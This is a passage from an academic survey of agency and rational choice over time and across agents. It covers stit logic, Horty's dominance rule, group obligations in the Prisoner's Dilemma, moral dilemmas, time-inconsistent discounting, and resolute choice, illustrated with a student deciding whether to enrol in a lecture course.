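Podgorski (2016) defends requirements that apply across time by arguing that reasoning takes time. People judge a whole train of thought to be rational or irrational, and no single moment contains all of it. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016), Hedden finds Podgorski's cases unconvincing but allows that there may be requirements on processes such as reasoning. He holds that these would derive from more basic requirements on single moments.

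*Time-Slice Rationality* is about belief, and Hedden discusses action elsewhere. Its argument is hard to extend to choices. Frank's beliefs stay stable without any rule across time because, for Hedden, the same evidence always calls for the same beliefs, but the same values and information do not always call for the same choice. Suppose the student could train as a lawyer or as a cellist, and neither life is better than the other, but they are not exactly equally good either. A month of law school does not settle the matter, so it is reasonable for her to switch to the cello, and a month later it is reasonable to switch back. Each choice is acceptable when she makes it, yet after ten years she is neither a lawyer nor a cellist. A defender of the single-moment view can say that the losses from switching eventually become large enough to decide the question. This is often true, but it makes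 her steadiness depend on how quickly those losses build up.

Some thinking about embedded agents has the same starting point but a different reason for it. Its basic unit is the "actor-moment", which takes one action and then becomes part of the world's past. Every action an embedded agent takes changes it at least slightly, so the agent that acts next is never quite the same. On this view, learning from a lecture is a mild form of self-modification, and self-modification is a special case of creating a successor. Treating an agent as persisting behind a fixed boundary works well for people and animals, which evolution has made durable. It may work less well for artificial agents, which could have more ways to influence what acts after them.

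The actor-moment is meant as an aid to thought, and it does not specify how long a moment lasts or what counts as an act. It also depends on similarity, because an actor-moment that cares about the future has to consider whether later actor-moments will be relevantly like it. The student at m0 who wonders whether anyone will attend the lecture on her behalf needs to know which later actor-moments to count as hers.

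### Plans that join choices

Ferrero accepts the starting point of the single-moment view, that a person can act or change her mind only in the present. He therefore speaks of "temporal selves", each a short-lived centre of present thought and action, and asks how they could make up one agent.

His answer begins with agents that fall short. A pigeon pecking seeds persists through the afternoon and benefits from all the pecking it does, but it has no idea of the afternoon as a whole. By contrast, an agent that existed for only a moment could, with enough foresight, plan years ahead, but it would have no control over the plan once it had acted. It would have to hope that later agents cooperated, and those that did might do so for their own reasons.

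Combining persistence with foresight is not sufficient either. A persisting agent's values can change completely, so her later self has no decisive reason to carry out a plan just because it was hers. Ferrero thinks the selves must also share a *practical standpoint*, the outlook that determines what an agent counts as her own and guides what she does. The selves of an integrated agent act from a single standpoint that covers the whole period, unlike two people who cooperate to paint a house but each keep their own standpoint.

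Bratman's theory, in which intentions settle questions in advance, explains much of how this works. According to the summary in *Agency and time* (Ferrero, 2022), the theory also holds that plans refer to one another across time. When the student opens the textbook, her intention to read a chapter refers back to her decision to take the course and forward to the exam. Bratman compares these links to the way the plans of players in a string quartet interlock, and describes governing one's own life as acting together with oneself.

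The best argument for using plans to connect an agent's choices is that some activities have a structure that is hard to explain without plans. A pile of stones can grow one stone at a time without anyone thinking about the pile, but someone building a house must choose each step for its place in the whole. Requiring a shared plan would also exclude the hybrids, since the friend's choice at m1 is not a step in the student's plan to take the course.

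Chrisoula Andreou objects that the argument assumes a unity that an agent may not have, an objection Ferrero also summarizes. If rationality means serving one's values as they are, the self at m1, which has its own values, has no clear reason to defer to those of m0 or to the standpoint of a whole life. Ferrero concedes much of this. A reluctant self can't be persuaded to accept a plan by being told that it is the same agent, because accepting the plan is part of what makes it the same agent in the relevant sense. The earlier self issues an "invitation" to continue as one agent, which the later self can refuse. People usually accept without noticing, but someone who has always lived from day to day and is suddenly asked to save for retirement may reasonably treat her older self as she would another person.

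Becoming an integrated agent has advantages. Such an agent can accept a hardship now for a larger benefit later without having to justify it as she would a hardship imposed on someone else, and she has a reason to keep her intentions stable. These advantages are reasons to want to be an integrated agent, but they do not show that everyone already is one. Hedden's claim that rationality does not require unity over time can therefore be true even if Bratman and Ferrero are right about how people achieve that unity.

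Integration also depends on the agent's commitment to holding her life together, which a series of choices leaves out. Ferrero requires this commitment but does not require the agent to succeed in carrying out her plans. Two versions of the student on h2 both sign up and stay home, so they take the same cells from the same menus. One still regards the course as hers and is annoyed with herself, while the other has come to think of it as the project of a person she used to be. Only the first is still acting as one agent with the student who signed up.

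## Conflicts between choices made at the same moment

While the student decides whether to sign up, other people are making choices too, and what happens next depends on everyone's choices. Stit theory gives each agent a separate menu at that moment, and each menu divides up the same set of histories. How agents can conflict depends on how their menus overlap.

### Independence of agents

Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Logics of individual and collective intentionality*, use the example of two agents looking after a plant. Call them Ann and Bob. Each can water the plant or do nothing. The plant dies if both water it or if neither does, and it lives if exactly one of them does. Suppose there is one history for each combination:

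| | Bob waters | Bob does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ann waters | g1: plant dies | g2: plant lives |
| Ann does nothing | g3: plant lives | g4: plant dies |

Ann's menu consists of the rows, {g1, g2} and {g3, g4}, and Bob's consists of the columns, {g1, g3} and {g2, g4}. *Independence of agents* requires every combination of one cell per agent to share at least one history. In symbols, if s picks a cell s(i) from the menu of each agent i, then the intersection of all the s(i) is not empty. For two agents, this means the table has no empty boxes. If g2 were missing, Ann could not water the plant unless Bob did too, so her choice would take away one of his. Troquard (2007), in *Independent agents in branching time*, explains the condition as meaning that no agent loses a choice because of what others choose at that moment.

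Independence depends on which combinations of choices are possible, not on how likely they are. Ann and Bob may water on the same days almost every week, but their menus are still independent if each could have chosen differently while the other's choice stayed the same. Exact copies of one program are a harder case, because their choices may have to match.

A group's menu contains every intersection formed by taking one cell from each member's menu. Ann and Bob's joint menu is {g1}, {g2}, {g3} and {g4}, so together they can see to it that the plant lives, which neither can do alone. By this definition, a group also sees to whatever any part of it sees to, even if the other members contribute nothing. Troquard notes that Belnap and his co-authors therefore proposed a stricter operator, under which a group sees to something only if no smaller part of the group would have been enough.

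Ann has a weaker power over the plant. For each choice Bob could make, she has one that would keep it alive. Game theorists call this *β-ability*, and they use *α-ability* for having a single choice that works whatever the others do. Ann's β-ability helps her little here, because she has to choose without seeing Bob's choice, but it matters for blame. Herzig and Lorini hold an agent responsible for a fact, in a basic sense, if the other agents' choices did not guarantee it. If both do nothing and the plant dies, Ann and Bob are each responsible, since either could have prevented it.

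Once groups are added, no finite set of axiom schemas is enough to axiomatize the logic with three or more agents, even without tenses, and no procedure can decide which of its formulas are valid.

### What one agent cannot do to another

Independence implies that if one agent can ensure A, no other agent can ensure not-A at the same moment. To prove this, suppose Ann has a cell K on which A is always true and Bob has a cell L on which A is always false. By independence, some history h lies in both K and L. A would then be both true and false on h, which is impossible. The same proof works for any two groups with no members in common.

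A less obvious consequence is that nobody can make another agent do something at the very moment that agent does it. Suppose Ann sees to it that Bob sees to it that A. Her cell overlaps each of his cells, so each of them contains a history on which he sees to A. A is therefore true throughout every cell of Bob's menu, and his cells cover all the histories, so A was settled anyway. For this reason, once there are two agents, "it is settled that A" can be defined as "Ann sees to it that Bob sees to it that A". Troquard uses this fact to simplify Xu's axioms. Xu's own axiom for two agents a and b states independence more directly:

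(◇[a]A ∧ ◇[b]B) → ◇([a]A ∧ [b]B)

If Ann can see to A and Bob can see to B, then both can happen together.

People do get each other to act. Lorini and Sartor (2014), in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, account for this by letting one choice come before the other. In their example, an apple, a banana and a pear are on a table, and the agent who chooses second likes apples best and pears least. If the first agent eats the apple, a rational second agent will eat the banana, though she could still eat the pear. The first agent has influenced her by changing her options, and the agents' options at any one moment remain independent of each other.

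### Two robots and one charger

Suppose two robots are equally close to the only free charger, and each has "take the charger" on its menu. Only one robot can have the charger, so these two cells share no history, and the model violates independence. A modeller who accepts the axiom has to describe the choices differently. Each robot can *reach* for the charger or wait. If only one reaches, it gets the charger. If both reach, the first robot gets it in at least one history and the second gets it in at least one other. If the first robot is so fast that it always wins, "take the charger" can be on its menu but not on the other's.

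One could object that this removes the conflict only by definition, since the robots are still competing for a charger even though their choices never clash in the model. The redescription also makes what a robot is credited with doing depend, oddly, on whether another robot could have interfered. Suppose the second robot waits and the first gets the charger. On this account, the first robot did not see to it that it got the charger, because the second could have reached for it and so the first robot's choice did not guarantee the result. The same movement would have counted as seeing to it if the second robot had been in another building. Many ordinary achievements become joint ones in this way, since someone nearby could usually have interfered.

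Dropping independence doesn't help, though Chellas's original 1969 operator did without it. The tree could then give both robots a "take" cell and leave out any history in which both take the charger. If either robot took it, the other would be guaranteed to leave it alone. But the model wouldn't represent both robots going for the charger at once, which is the conflict the modeller wanted to describe. Under independence, the tree has to include that combination, and the modeller has to decide what can happen there.

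A weaker axiom could require only that every *two* agents' choices be compatible. Suppose three robots share two chargers, and the tree contains every combination of taking and leaving except the one in which all three take. Any two choices by different robots then share a history, so no robot can ensure what another can prevent. But if two robots take the chargers, together they see to it that the third, choosing at the same moment, does not. Pairwise independence therefore stops any one agent from restricting another's choice, but allows a group to do so. This is why Xu's axioms form a series, one for each number of agents, and the axiom for three does not follow from the axiom for two.

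Broersen and Meyer (2014), in *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic*, call independence the central axiom of stit theory. They interpret it as freedom of choice, which they distinguish from freedom of action and freedom of will, and they add operators for what agents know so that the logic can distinguish choosing from acting and failing. On this reading, a robot that reaches and misses was still free to choose to reach, but its attempt failed. Independence therefore moves the conflict from the robots' choices to the results of those choices. It also requires the modeller to describe each agent's choices so that every one is compatible with any choice open to the other agents.

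### Horty's dominance rule

Agents can also conflict in what they ought to do. John Horty, in *Agency and obligation*, and in his later book *Agency and deontic logic* (2001), derived obligations from menus and the values of histories, using an idea from the theory of decisions under uncertainty. For finite menus, his rule has four parts:

- A cell K′ is *at least as good as* a cell K if, for every combination S of the other agents' choices, each history in K′ ∩ S is worth at least as much as each history in K ∩ S.
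- K′ *dominates* K if K′ is at least as good as K, but K is not at least as good as K′.
- A cell is *optimal* if no other cell on the menu dominates it.
- The agent *ought to see to it that* A if every optimal cell guarantees A.

Without independence, some of these intersections could be empty, and the comparison would then hold trivially.

At m0 the student is the only agent, so there are no combinations to consider. Signing up can lead to h1 (worth 1) or h2 (worth -1), while declining leads to h3 (worth 0), so neither choice dominates the other. Both cells are therefore optimal, and she has no obligation to sign up or to decline.

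On a rival analysis, an agent ought to do something if it ought to be the case that she does it, which in this example means that she does it on the best history, h1. The student enrols on h1, so by this analysis she ought to enrol. But enrolling also leaves her worst history possible, which suggests why Horty rejected the analysis. That danger comes from her own later choice, so her case also involves a conflict within one agent over time.

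The dominance rule is very cautious, and it doesn't use probabilities even when they are available. If h1 were worth a million and h2 remained at -1, signing up would still not be obligatory, however likely the student was to attend. If h2 were worth 0, signing up would be obligatory even if she were almost certain to stay home. The rule suits situations in which nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

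Independence ensures that the obligations of separate agents are compatible. Suppose that Ann ought to see to A and Bob ought to see to not-A. If their menus are finite, each has at least one optimal cell, because a chain of cells in which each dominates the one before must end. Ann's optimal cell guarantees A and Bob's guarantees not-A. But by independence the two cells share a history, and A and not-A would both have to hold on it, which is impossible. The proof doesn't depend on whose values determine which cells are optimal, so even two people with opposed interests can always both do what they ought to do.

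A rule that considers only optimal choices can fail when an agent has infinitely many choices. If an agent can name any whole number and larger numbers are always better, no choice is optimal, so it is trivially true that every optimal choice guarantees A, even when A is a contradiction. Horty's general definition avoids this by requiring that for each choice that doesn't guarantee A, there is a better one that does, and that every choice at least as good as that better one also guarantees A.

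### Groups and interests

Conflicts return when obligations depend on whose interest they serve and which group has them. In *Conflicting Obligations in Multi-agent Deontic Logic* (2006), Kooi and Tamminga extended Horty's logic so that agents could value histories differently. In *Moral conflicts between groups of agents* (2008), they studied sentences of the form "in the interest of group F, group G ought to see to it that A". They defined a group's value for a history as the average of its members' values, and applied the dominance rule to the choices the group could make jointly.

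Their illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police question two suspects, Abelard and Eloise, in separate rooms and offer each the same deal. With the sentences that Troquard uses, given in years for Abelard and then Eloise, the table is:

| | Eloise confesses | Eloise stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Abelard confesses | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Abelard stays silent | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Abelard ought to confess in his own interest, since he then gets six years instead of ten if Eloise confesses, and none instead of two if she doesn't. Eloise ought to confess for the same reason. These obligations do not conflict, since both can confess, but if both do, each gets six years.

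In the interest of the pair, however, Abelard ought to stay silent. His silence reduces their average sentence from six years to five if Eloise confesses, and from five to two if she is silent. Abelard therefore has two obligations that he cannot both fulfil, one in his own interest and one in the pair's. The first also conflicts with an obligation of the pair, which ought, in its own interest, to see to it that both stay silent. Independence does not prevent this conflict, because Abelard belongs to the pair and cannot take two different cells of one menu.

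Kooi and Tamminga rule out conflict for a single group with a single interest, and give a necessary and sufficient condition for conflict to be possible with two groups or two interests. Two groups can conflict even if they share an interest. Suppose a charity has identical parcels at a north depot and a south depot and needs only one of them loaded, which takes two people. Ann can go to the north depot or stay home, Cy can go to the south depot or stay home, and Bob can go to either depot. Every history in which two of them load a parcel is worth 1 to all three, and every other history is worth 0.

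Ann and Bob can guarantee that a parcel gets loaded by meeting at the north depot. Any other joint choice either fails or depends on Cy, so by the dominance rule they ought to meet there. By the same reasoning, Bob and Cy ought to meet at the south depot. Bob cannot do both, so one pair will fail to meet its obligation even if a parcel gets loaded. This looks more like a defect of the rule than a moral conflict. Each pair treats the third person's behaviour as unknown, so a second way to succeed produces a second, incompatible obligation. All three together face no such conflict, because their only obligation as a group is to get a parcel loaded.

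The opposite problem arises with the plant, if its survival is worth 1 and its death 0. Neither watering it nor doing nothing dominates for Ann or for Bob, so neither agent is obliged to water it or to do nothing. Together they ought to see to it that the plant lives. If both do nothing, it dies, although neither has broken an individual obligation. Conditional obligations help only a little. Given that Bob does nothing, Ann ought to water the plant, and given that he waters it, she ought not to. Both g2 and g3 are therefore *Nash equilibria*, outcomes in which each agent's choice is a best reply to the other's, but this doesn't settle which one Ann should aim for.

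Some philosophers conclude from such cases that individual morality must include a duty to cooperate. *Cooperation, ‘Ought Morally’, and Principles of Moral Harmony* defends the view that a person ought simply to do the best she can, and argues that the cases do not refute it. Tamminga and Hindriks (2020) hold that when a group has an obligation, each member acquires an obligation to help the group fulfil it. For Ann, this might mean asking Bob about his plans beforehand. Dietz (2021) denies that members must always play their part, because a member can have reasons against it that the group does not share. Abelard would have such a reason if a long prison sentence would leave his children with no one to look after them.

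### What it costs to allow dilemmas

A conflict of duties is a dilemma only if neither duty outweighs the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* begins with a case from Plato's *Republic* in which someone has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is no longer in his right mind. People ought to repay their debts, but returning the weapon would be wrong, so one duty outweighs the other and the case is not a dilemma. For an example of a dilemma, suppose a lifeguard can reach only one of two drowning swimmers, but she ought to save the first and also ought to save the second, and neither duty outweighs the other.

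Two common principles make this impossible. By *agglomeration*, if she ought to do A and ought to do B, she ought to do both. By "ought implies can", it follows that she can do both, but she cannot. Kooi and Tamminga's logic contains both principles for a single group with a single interest, so such a group never faces a conflict in it. Agglomeration also follows from Horty's rule, under which an obligation is whatever holds on every history in the optimal cells. If A and B each hold on all of those histories, so does their conjunction. A logic without agglomeration needs a different kind of rule, such as counting A as obligatory if at least one of several independent duties requires it.

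Giving up agglomeration is not enough, because two other principles lead to the same result. She ought to save the first swimmer, which entails not saving the second. If she ought to do whatever her obligations entail, she ought not to save the second swimmer, whom she also ought to save. This contradicts the principle that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. One could reject the principle about entailment, which has other problems. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges* notes that this principle lets one infer "you ought to mail or burn the letter" from "you ought to mail the letter", a result known as Ross's paradox.

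A logic that gives up "ought implies can" but keeps agglomeration must also restrict entailment. The lifeguard would be obligated to do something impossible, and because an impossibility entails everything in classical logic, she would otherwise be obligated to do everything. A logic of real dilemmas therefore has to reject at least one principle from each pair.

Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, takes these paradoxes as a reason to doubt that dilemmas exist. He accepts that some conflicts have no solution, but holds that the lifeguard's only obligation, all things considered, is to save one swimmer or the other. The dominance rule gives the same answer. If the two rescues are worth the same and saving nobody is worth less, both rescues are optimal, and the only thing they both guarantee is that she saves someone. Those who believe in dilemmas can reply that she may reasonably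 feel guilty about the swimmer she left, and that on Brink's account she has broken no obligation that would explain the guilt. He could answer that she can regret the death without having done wrong.

Kooi and Tamminga keep all the principles by attaching each obligation to an interest. Abelard ought to confess in his own interest and ought to stay silent in the pair's interest, and the principles apply only among obligations that serve the same interest. By Brink's standard this is not yet a dilemma, because neither claim is about what Abelard ought to do all things considered.

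## Conflicts between an agent's earlier and later choices

At m0, the student thinks it is best to sign up and attend. By m1 she may disagree, even though she has learned nothing new and everything has gone as she expected. Economists call this *time inconsistency*. It occurs when an agent makes the plan she thinks is best, but no longer thinks so when the time comes to carry it out.

### Where the student's values come from

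The values of the three histories follow from the student's gains and losses. Signing up brings an immediate loss of 1. Attending brings a loss of 6 at m1, in sleep and effort, and a gain of 10 some time afterwards. Neither declining nor staying home brings any gain or loss. At any moment, she counts the gains and losses of that moment in full and all later ones at half.

| History | Judged at m0 | Judged at m1 |
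|---|---|---|
| h1: signs up and attends | -1 + (-6 + 10)/2 = 1 | -6 + 10/2 = -1 |
| h2: signs up and stays home | -1 | 0 |
| h3: declines | 0 | no longer possible |

The last column omits the 1 she has already paid because it is the same on h1 and h2. At m0, the cost and benefit of attending are both in the future, so she halves both, and the benefit remains larger. At m1, the cost is immediate, so she halves only the benefit.

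What she does depends on whether she foresees this change and whether she can bind herself:

- A *naive* student assumes that she will keep to her plan. She signs up in order to attend, then stays home, and so ends up on h2, the worst history by her own judgement at m0.
- A *sophisticated* student knows that she would stay home. For her, signing up is worth -1, so she declines.
- A student who can commit herself at m0 signs up and attends.

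Commitment is worth up to 1 to the sophisticated student, the difference in value between h1 and h3. She might not have to pay anything for it. She can promise to pay a friend if she stays home. Any sum worth more than 1 to her at m1 is enough to get her to the lecture, and she then keeps the money.

The classic analysis, Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), considers a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period and may revise the plan at any time. Strotz called binding oneself "precommitment", and did it himself by taking his salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, although he could have used the interest. He called the sophisticated student's approach, choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow, "consistent planning". He thought uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities was the main reason people don't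 precommit more often, since they will give something up to keep their options open. For example, a student who might fall ill before the lecture has a reason not to promise her friend the money.

### Which discounting rules are consistent

Strotz separated two reasons for giving a future date more or less weight. He might care about champagne next September 26 because it is his birthday, a reason that stays the same as the date approaches. He might also care less about it because it is far away, and that reason weakens as the date gets closer. Only weights that depend on distance create conflicts. They create none if they shrink by the same factor with every unit of time, which is called *exponential* or *geometric* discounting. Strotz called this the harmony case.

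Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended his result to agents whose way of discounting can change with age. Write d(k,t) for the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. They proved that the agent's plans are consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number α such that

d(k,t) = α · d(1,t) for every t from k onwards.

The later agent may multiply all the remaining weights by the same positive number, but she must keep their ratios. One direction of the proof is easy, since multiplying the value of every plan by the same positive number does not change which plan is best. For the other direction, suppose the ratio between the weights of two future steps changes. Then some environment offers a choice between a reward at one step and a reward at the other, sized so that the old ratio favours one and the new ratio favours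 the other.

The student fails this test. At m0 she gives the day of the lecture and the time afterwards a weight of one half each. At m1 she gives them weights of 1 and one half, respectively.

If the weights depend only on distance, the theorem leaves geometric discounting as the only consistent rule. Experiments suggest that many people do not discount this way. Lattimore and Hutter mention that people commonly prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. A *hyperbolic* rule, which divides the value of a reward n days away by 1 + κn, produces this reversal. With κ = 0.2, the $110 is initially worth 15.3 and the $100 is worth 14.3, but a month later they are worth 91.7 and 100.

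The theorem also explains a difference between two simple rules that ignore the far future. An agent with a *fixed lifetime* counts all rewards equally up to some step m and none after it. Whenever she reconsiders, she counts the same remaining steps as before, so she is consistent. An agent with a *sliding horizon* counts only the next few steps from wherever she is. With a horizon of two steps, step 3 has no weight for her at step 1 and full weight at step 2, so she can be inconsistent.

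A sliding horizon can make an agent postpone a reward forever. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward grows from 1/2 at step 1 to 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead always plans to wait once more and then collect, so it never collects and gets nothing. A geometric agent that discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step collects 3/4 at step 3. A fixed lifetime also prevents endless waiting, and *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) adopts it for the sake of consistency, but the designer has to know the lifetime in advance.

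In practice the danger may be small. Game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, which is a sliding horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter think this seldom causes problems because few games reward delay in this way. They also proved that an agent whose weights are nearly consistent loses little, as judged by its initial preferences, so rounding errors in a geometric rule do little harm.

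A group's choices can be inconsistent over time even if each member's are consistent. *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) notes that people who each discount at a constant rate may have a collective rate that is not constant, if their rates differ. Suppose a committee of two averages the weights its members give to future benefits, and one member's weight is multiplied by 0.9 for each year of delay while the other's is multiplied by 0.5. The average weight is 0.7 after one year and 0.53 after two. By the tenth year the impatient member's weight is negligible, and the average falls by only about 10% a year. The committee therefore plans to be patient in later years, but when those years arrive it averages the weights afresh and is impatient again.

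Besides discounting, *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) lists habit formation and "mean-variance" preferences as sources of the problem. Investors use mean-variance preferences to trade expected gains against risk. Suppose someone values a gamble at its mean minus its variance. If a fair coin lands tails, she gets nothing, and if it lands heads, she may take either 1 or 3. Before the toss, a plan to take 3 has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25, so it is worth -0.75. A plan to take 1 has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it is worth 0.25, and she should plan to take 1. Once the coin has landed heads, no risk remains, and she would rather have 3.

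Minimizing regret can also make a plan depend on commitment. In *Pandora's Box Reopened*, Auster and Che (2026) study a person who pays to open boxes in search of a prize, does not know the odds, and wants to minimize her greatest possible regret. They mostly assume that she can commit to a search plan at the start. If all the boxes cost the same to open, their results also hold when she can reconsider along the way.

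### A game between successive selves

Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals." He compared this individual to a family of brothers in which the eldest divides the income from an estate each year, favours some brothers over others, then dies and leaves the next eldest in charge. Robert Pollak distinguished naive from sophisticated planners in 1968. In 1973 Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari treated the decision-maker in each period as a separate player and looked for Nash equilibria among them.

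Reinhard Selten's *agent form* of a game, from 1975, similarly gives each player a separate agent for every situation in which that player might have to move. Selten's agents keep the payoffs of the player they act for, whereas successive selves each have their own. The student becomes two players, one who chooses from the menu at m0 and another who chooses from the menu at m1. They are the same person only in whatever sense a series of choices belongs to one agent.

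We solve the game by starting with the last choice. The player at m1 stays home, because 0 is more than -1. The player at m0 then compares h2, worth -1, with h3, worth 0, and declines. The resulting policy, "decline, and stay home if enrolled", is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, meaning no player could do better by changing her own choice at any moment, including moments that the policy never reaches.

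Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin's term from 1999, a *perception-perfect strategy*, covers naive agents too. In such a strategy, the agent's choice at each moment is the best one by her preferences at that moment, given what she believes she will do later. A common formal version uses two discount factors. The agent at step t picks the action a that maximizes

u(a) + βδ · V(a),

where u(a) is the immediate payoff and V(a) is the expected value of everything from the next step on, given how she expects to act then. Within V, each further step of delay costs another factor of δ. The factor β applies once, between now and everything later, and β below 1 is *present bias*. The student has β = 1/2 and δ = 1. If she is sophisticated, V rests on what she will really do. If she is naive, it rests on what she now wants herself to do. Both versions of her stay home at m1, and only their beliefs lead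 them to act differently at m0.

*Aggregating utility across time* argues that treating one's future self like another agent turns every decision into a single choice, because the later choices become part of the circumstances. The agent then ranks whole sequences of events by her present preferences. The essay argues against adding up a separate utility for each stage, because the result depends on where the scale's zero point is set. A life of eleven stages worth 1 each has a higher total than a life of one stage worth 10, but subtracting 2 from every stage changes the totals to -11 and 8. The student's sums avoid this problem as long as they cover the same period in every history, since moving the zero point then changes all the totals equally.

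Games longer than the student's can have more than one equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter proved that at least one exists even with infinitely many steps, provided that rewards in the distant future matter little enough. Their agent with the two-step horizon has exactly two equilibria, one in which it collects the reward at any odd step and one in which it collects at any even step. The present self should wait if the next self will collect, but should collect now if the next self will wait, because the reward would then fall outside its horizon. The first self prefers the even-step equilibrium, which gives 2/3 instead of 1/2. But the selves' preferences do not always determine which equilibrium they will play, and Lattimore and Hutter consider this another reason to give agents consistent preferences.

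Strotz thought a consistent planner would act like someone with a suitable constant discount rate. This does not always hold in Lattimore and Hutter's setting. They describe an agent whose equilibrium behaviour does not match the best plan under any fixed set of weights.

In continuous time, even defining equilibrium is difficult, because a self that controls only one instant cannot affect anything. Ekeland and Lazrak (2006) analysed equilibria for this case in *Being serious about non-commitment*. In *Equilibrium Policy on Dividend and Capital Injection under Time-inconsistent Preferences*, Hu and Zhou (2025) use a version in which the present self may deviate for a short time ε. If J is the value of the policy and J(ε) is its value with the deviation, the policy is an equilibrium when the lower limit of (J - J(ε))/ε as ε shrinks to zero is never negative.

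Hu and Zhou apply this to an insurance company whose shareholders have different discount rates. In one equilibrium, the shareholders pay themselves dividends when the company's surplus is above one threshold and add money when it falls below a lower one. If adding money is too expensive, they never do it.

*Variance strikes back* (Possamaï and Rossato, 2025) explains a weakness in the definition. The definition tests only the rate of change, and a zero rate of change does not guarantee a maximum, so a self may still gain by deviating. Huang and Zhou proposed a "strong" equilibrium that avoids this, but He and Jiang found that some problems have none. They therefore suggested a "regular" equilibrium, which is more demanding than the original definition.

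Possamaï and Rossato combine these conflicts with conflicts between different agents. Each player has mean-variance preferences and faces both the other players and its own later selves. In equilibrium, neither a player nor any of its later selves gains by deviating, given what the other players do. They also prove that when all players are alike and a simpler model with a continuum of players has only one equilibrium, the game's equilibria approach that equilibrium as the number of players grows.

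### Seeing the conflict from outside

An observer who sees only what people choose may be unable to tell whether their earlier and later selves disagree. For example, a classmate of the student might have no present bias but discount steeply, with β = 1 and δ = 1/2. At m1, attending is worth -6 + 5 = -1 to him, as it is to the student. At m0, signing up and attending is worth -1 - 3 + 2.5 = -1.5 to him. If the student is sophisticated, both decline to sign up and both would stay home if enrolled, even though the classmate's earlier and later selves agree.

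The same ambiguity can arise when people act on their plans for some time. Suppose someone has a cake to eat over three days, values each day's portion by its logarithm, and gives later days half weight, as the student does. On the first day she eats half the cake and plans to eat a quarter on each of the others. On the second day she changes her mind and eats a third of the original cake, leaving a sixth. Had she foreseen this, she would still have eaten half on the first day, because with logarithmic values the way she later divides the rest does not affect how much is worth leaving. This is an instance of Pollak's result, discussed in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, that naive and sophisticated plans always agree for such preferences.

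Someone who never changes her mind would choose the same three portions if she gave the days fixed weights of 3, 2 and 1. Donaldson and Selden (1981) concluded in *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes* that observing what a person buys cannot show whether her tastes change, unless one greatly restricts the preferences she might have.

Economists face this difficulty when they estimate present bias from real choices. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020; reissued 2025) begins with the result that, in the standard kind of model, any values of β and δ fit the data, given suitable assumptions about what people enjoy. Researchers therefore assume that some factor changes the future consequences of a choice but not its immediate payoff. With two such assumptions, only a limited number of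 pairs of β and δ can fit.

In practice this is not enough. In their simulations, Abbring and colleagues can estimate the product βδ precisely but neither factor alone, because the two are almost interchangeable in the equations. They recommend looking for preference reversals or for willingness to restrict one's own future options. Offering the student and her classmate a way to commit to attending would distinguish them, since only she would pay for it.

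Defining an agent as a series of choices has the same limit. The student and her classmate choose the same option from the same menu, and even their full policies would not show which of them has conflicting earlier and later preferences. The difference appears only when the menu also includes an option to commit.

### Whether lost options matter

When the student reaches m1, declining is no longer an option. In papers of 1976 and 1988, the economist Peter Hammond held that lost options should make no difference. Under his principle of *consequentialism*, an agent partway through a decision tree should choose as she would if the remaining part were the whole problem. Someone with the student's preferences at m1 who had been enrolled by a clerk's mistake would stay home, so the student who signed up on purpose should too. Hammond's example was a potential addict who would most like to enjoy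 a drug and then stop, and would otherwise prefer never to start, but knows that he would not stop. He should never start, just as the sophisticated student should decline.

Hammond showed that an agent who obeys the principle in every possible tree, including trees with chance events, must satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom requires that a preference between two gambles not depend on a further outcome that both would yield with the same probability. Maurice Allais had shown in 1953 that many people's choices violate the axiom, and a common argument was that such people would be inconsistent over time and open to exploitation.

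Mark Machina replied in 1989 that this argument assumes what it sets out to prove. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If lost options do not matter, she has to agree, both now and after every later toss. Machina thinks she can reasonably tell Benjamin he has had his chance.

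Hammond's defenders can describe the outcomes more fully, distinguishing "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" from "Abigail gets the treat". Once the mother's preferences reflect this difference, the principle no longer requires her to toss again. But the toss was fair only if there is another history, branching off at the toss, on which Benjamin won. The fuller description therefore includes a fact about a branch that was not taken. Without a limit on which such facts belong in an outcome, outcomes can include anything about the agent's lost options, and the principle rules nothing out.

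Machina's position also has an awkward consequence. The person who subtracts variance from the mean could take 1 instead of 3 after the coin lands heads, because tails had been possible. She would give up 2 to reduce a risk that is already over. Lost options therefore seem to matter for some reasons, such as fairness, but not for others.

Machina's defence also does not apply directly to the student. The mother ranks the whole histories the same way before and after the toss, so she has no conflict to reconcile. The student ranks h1 above h2 at m0 but below it at m1, so she needs a reason to attend that still holds after her ranking reverses.

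### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen offered such a reason in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A *resolute* agent adopts the plan that is best at the start and carries it out because she has adopted it, without a penalty or other device to enforce it. McClennen's argument is practical, since the resolute student reaches h1, while the sophisticated student settles for h3 or looks for a way to bind herself, which often takes money or effort.

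For a single lecture, the argument is not very convincing at m1, because the gain is measured by the student's standards at m0, and by her standards at m1 she loses 1 by getting out of bed.

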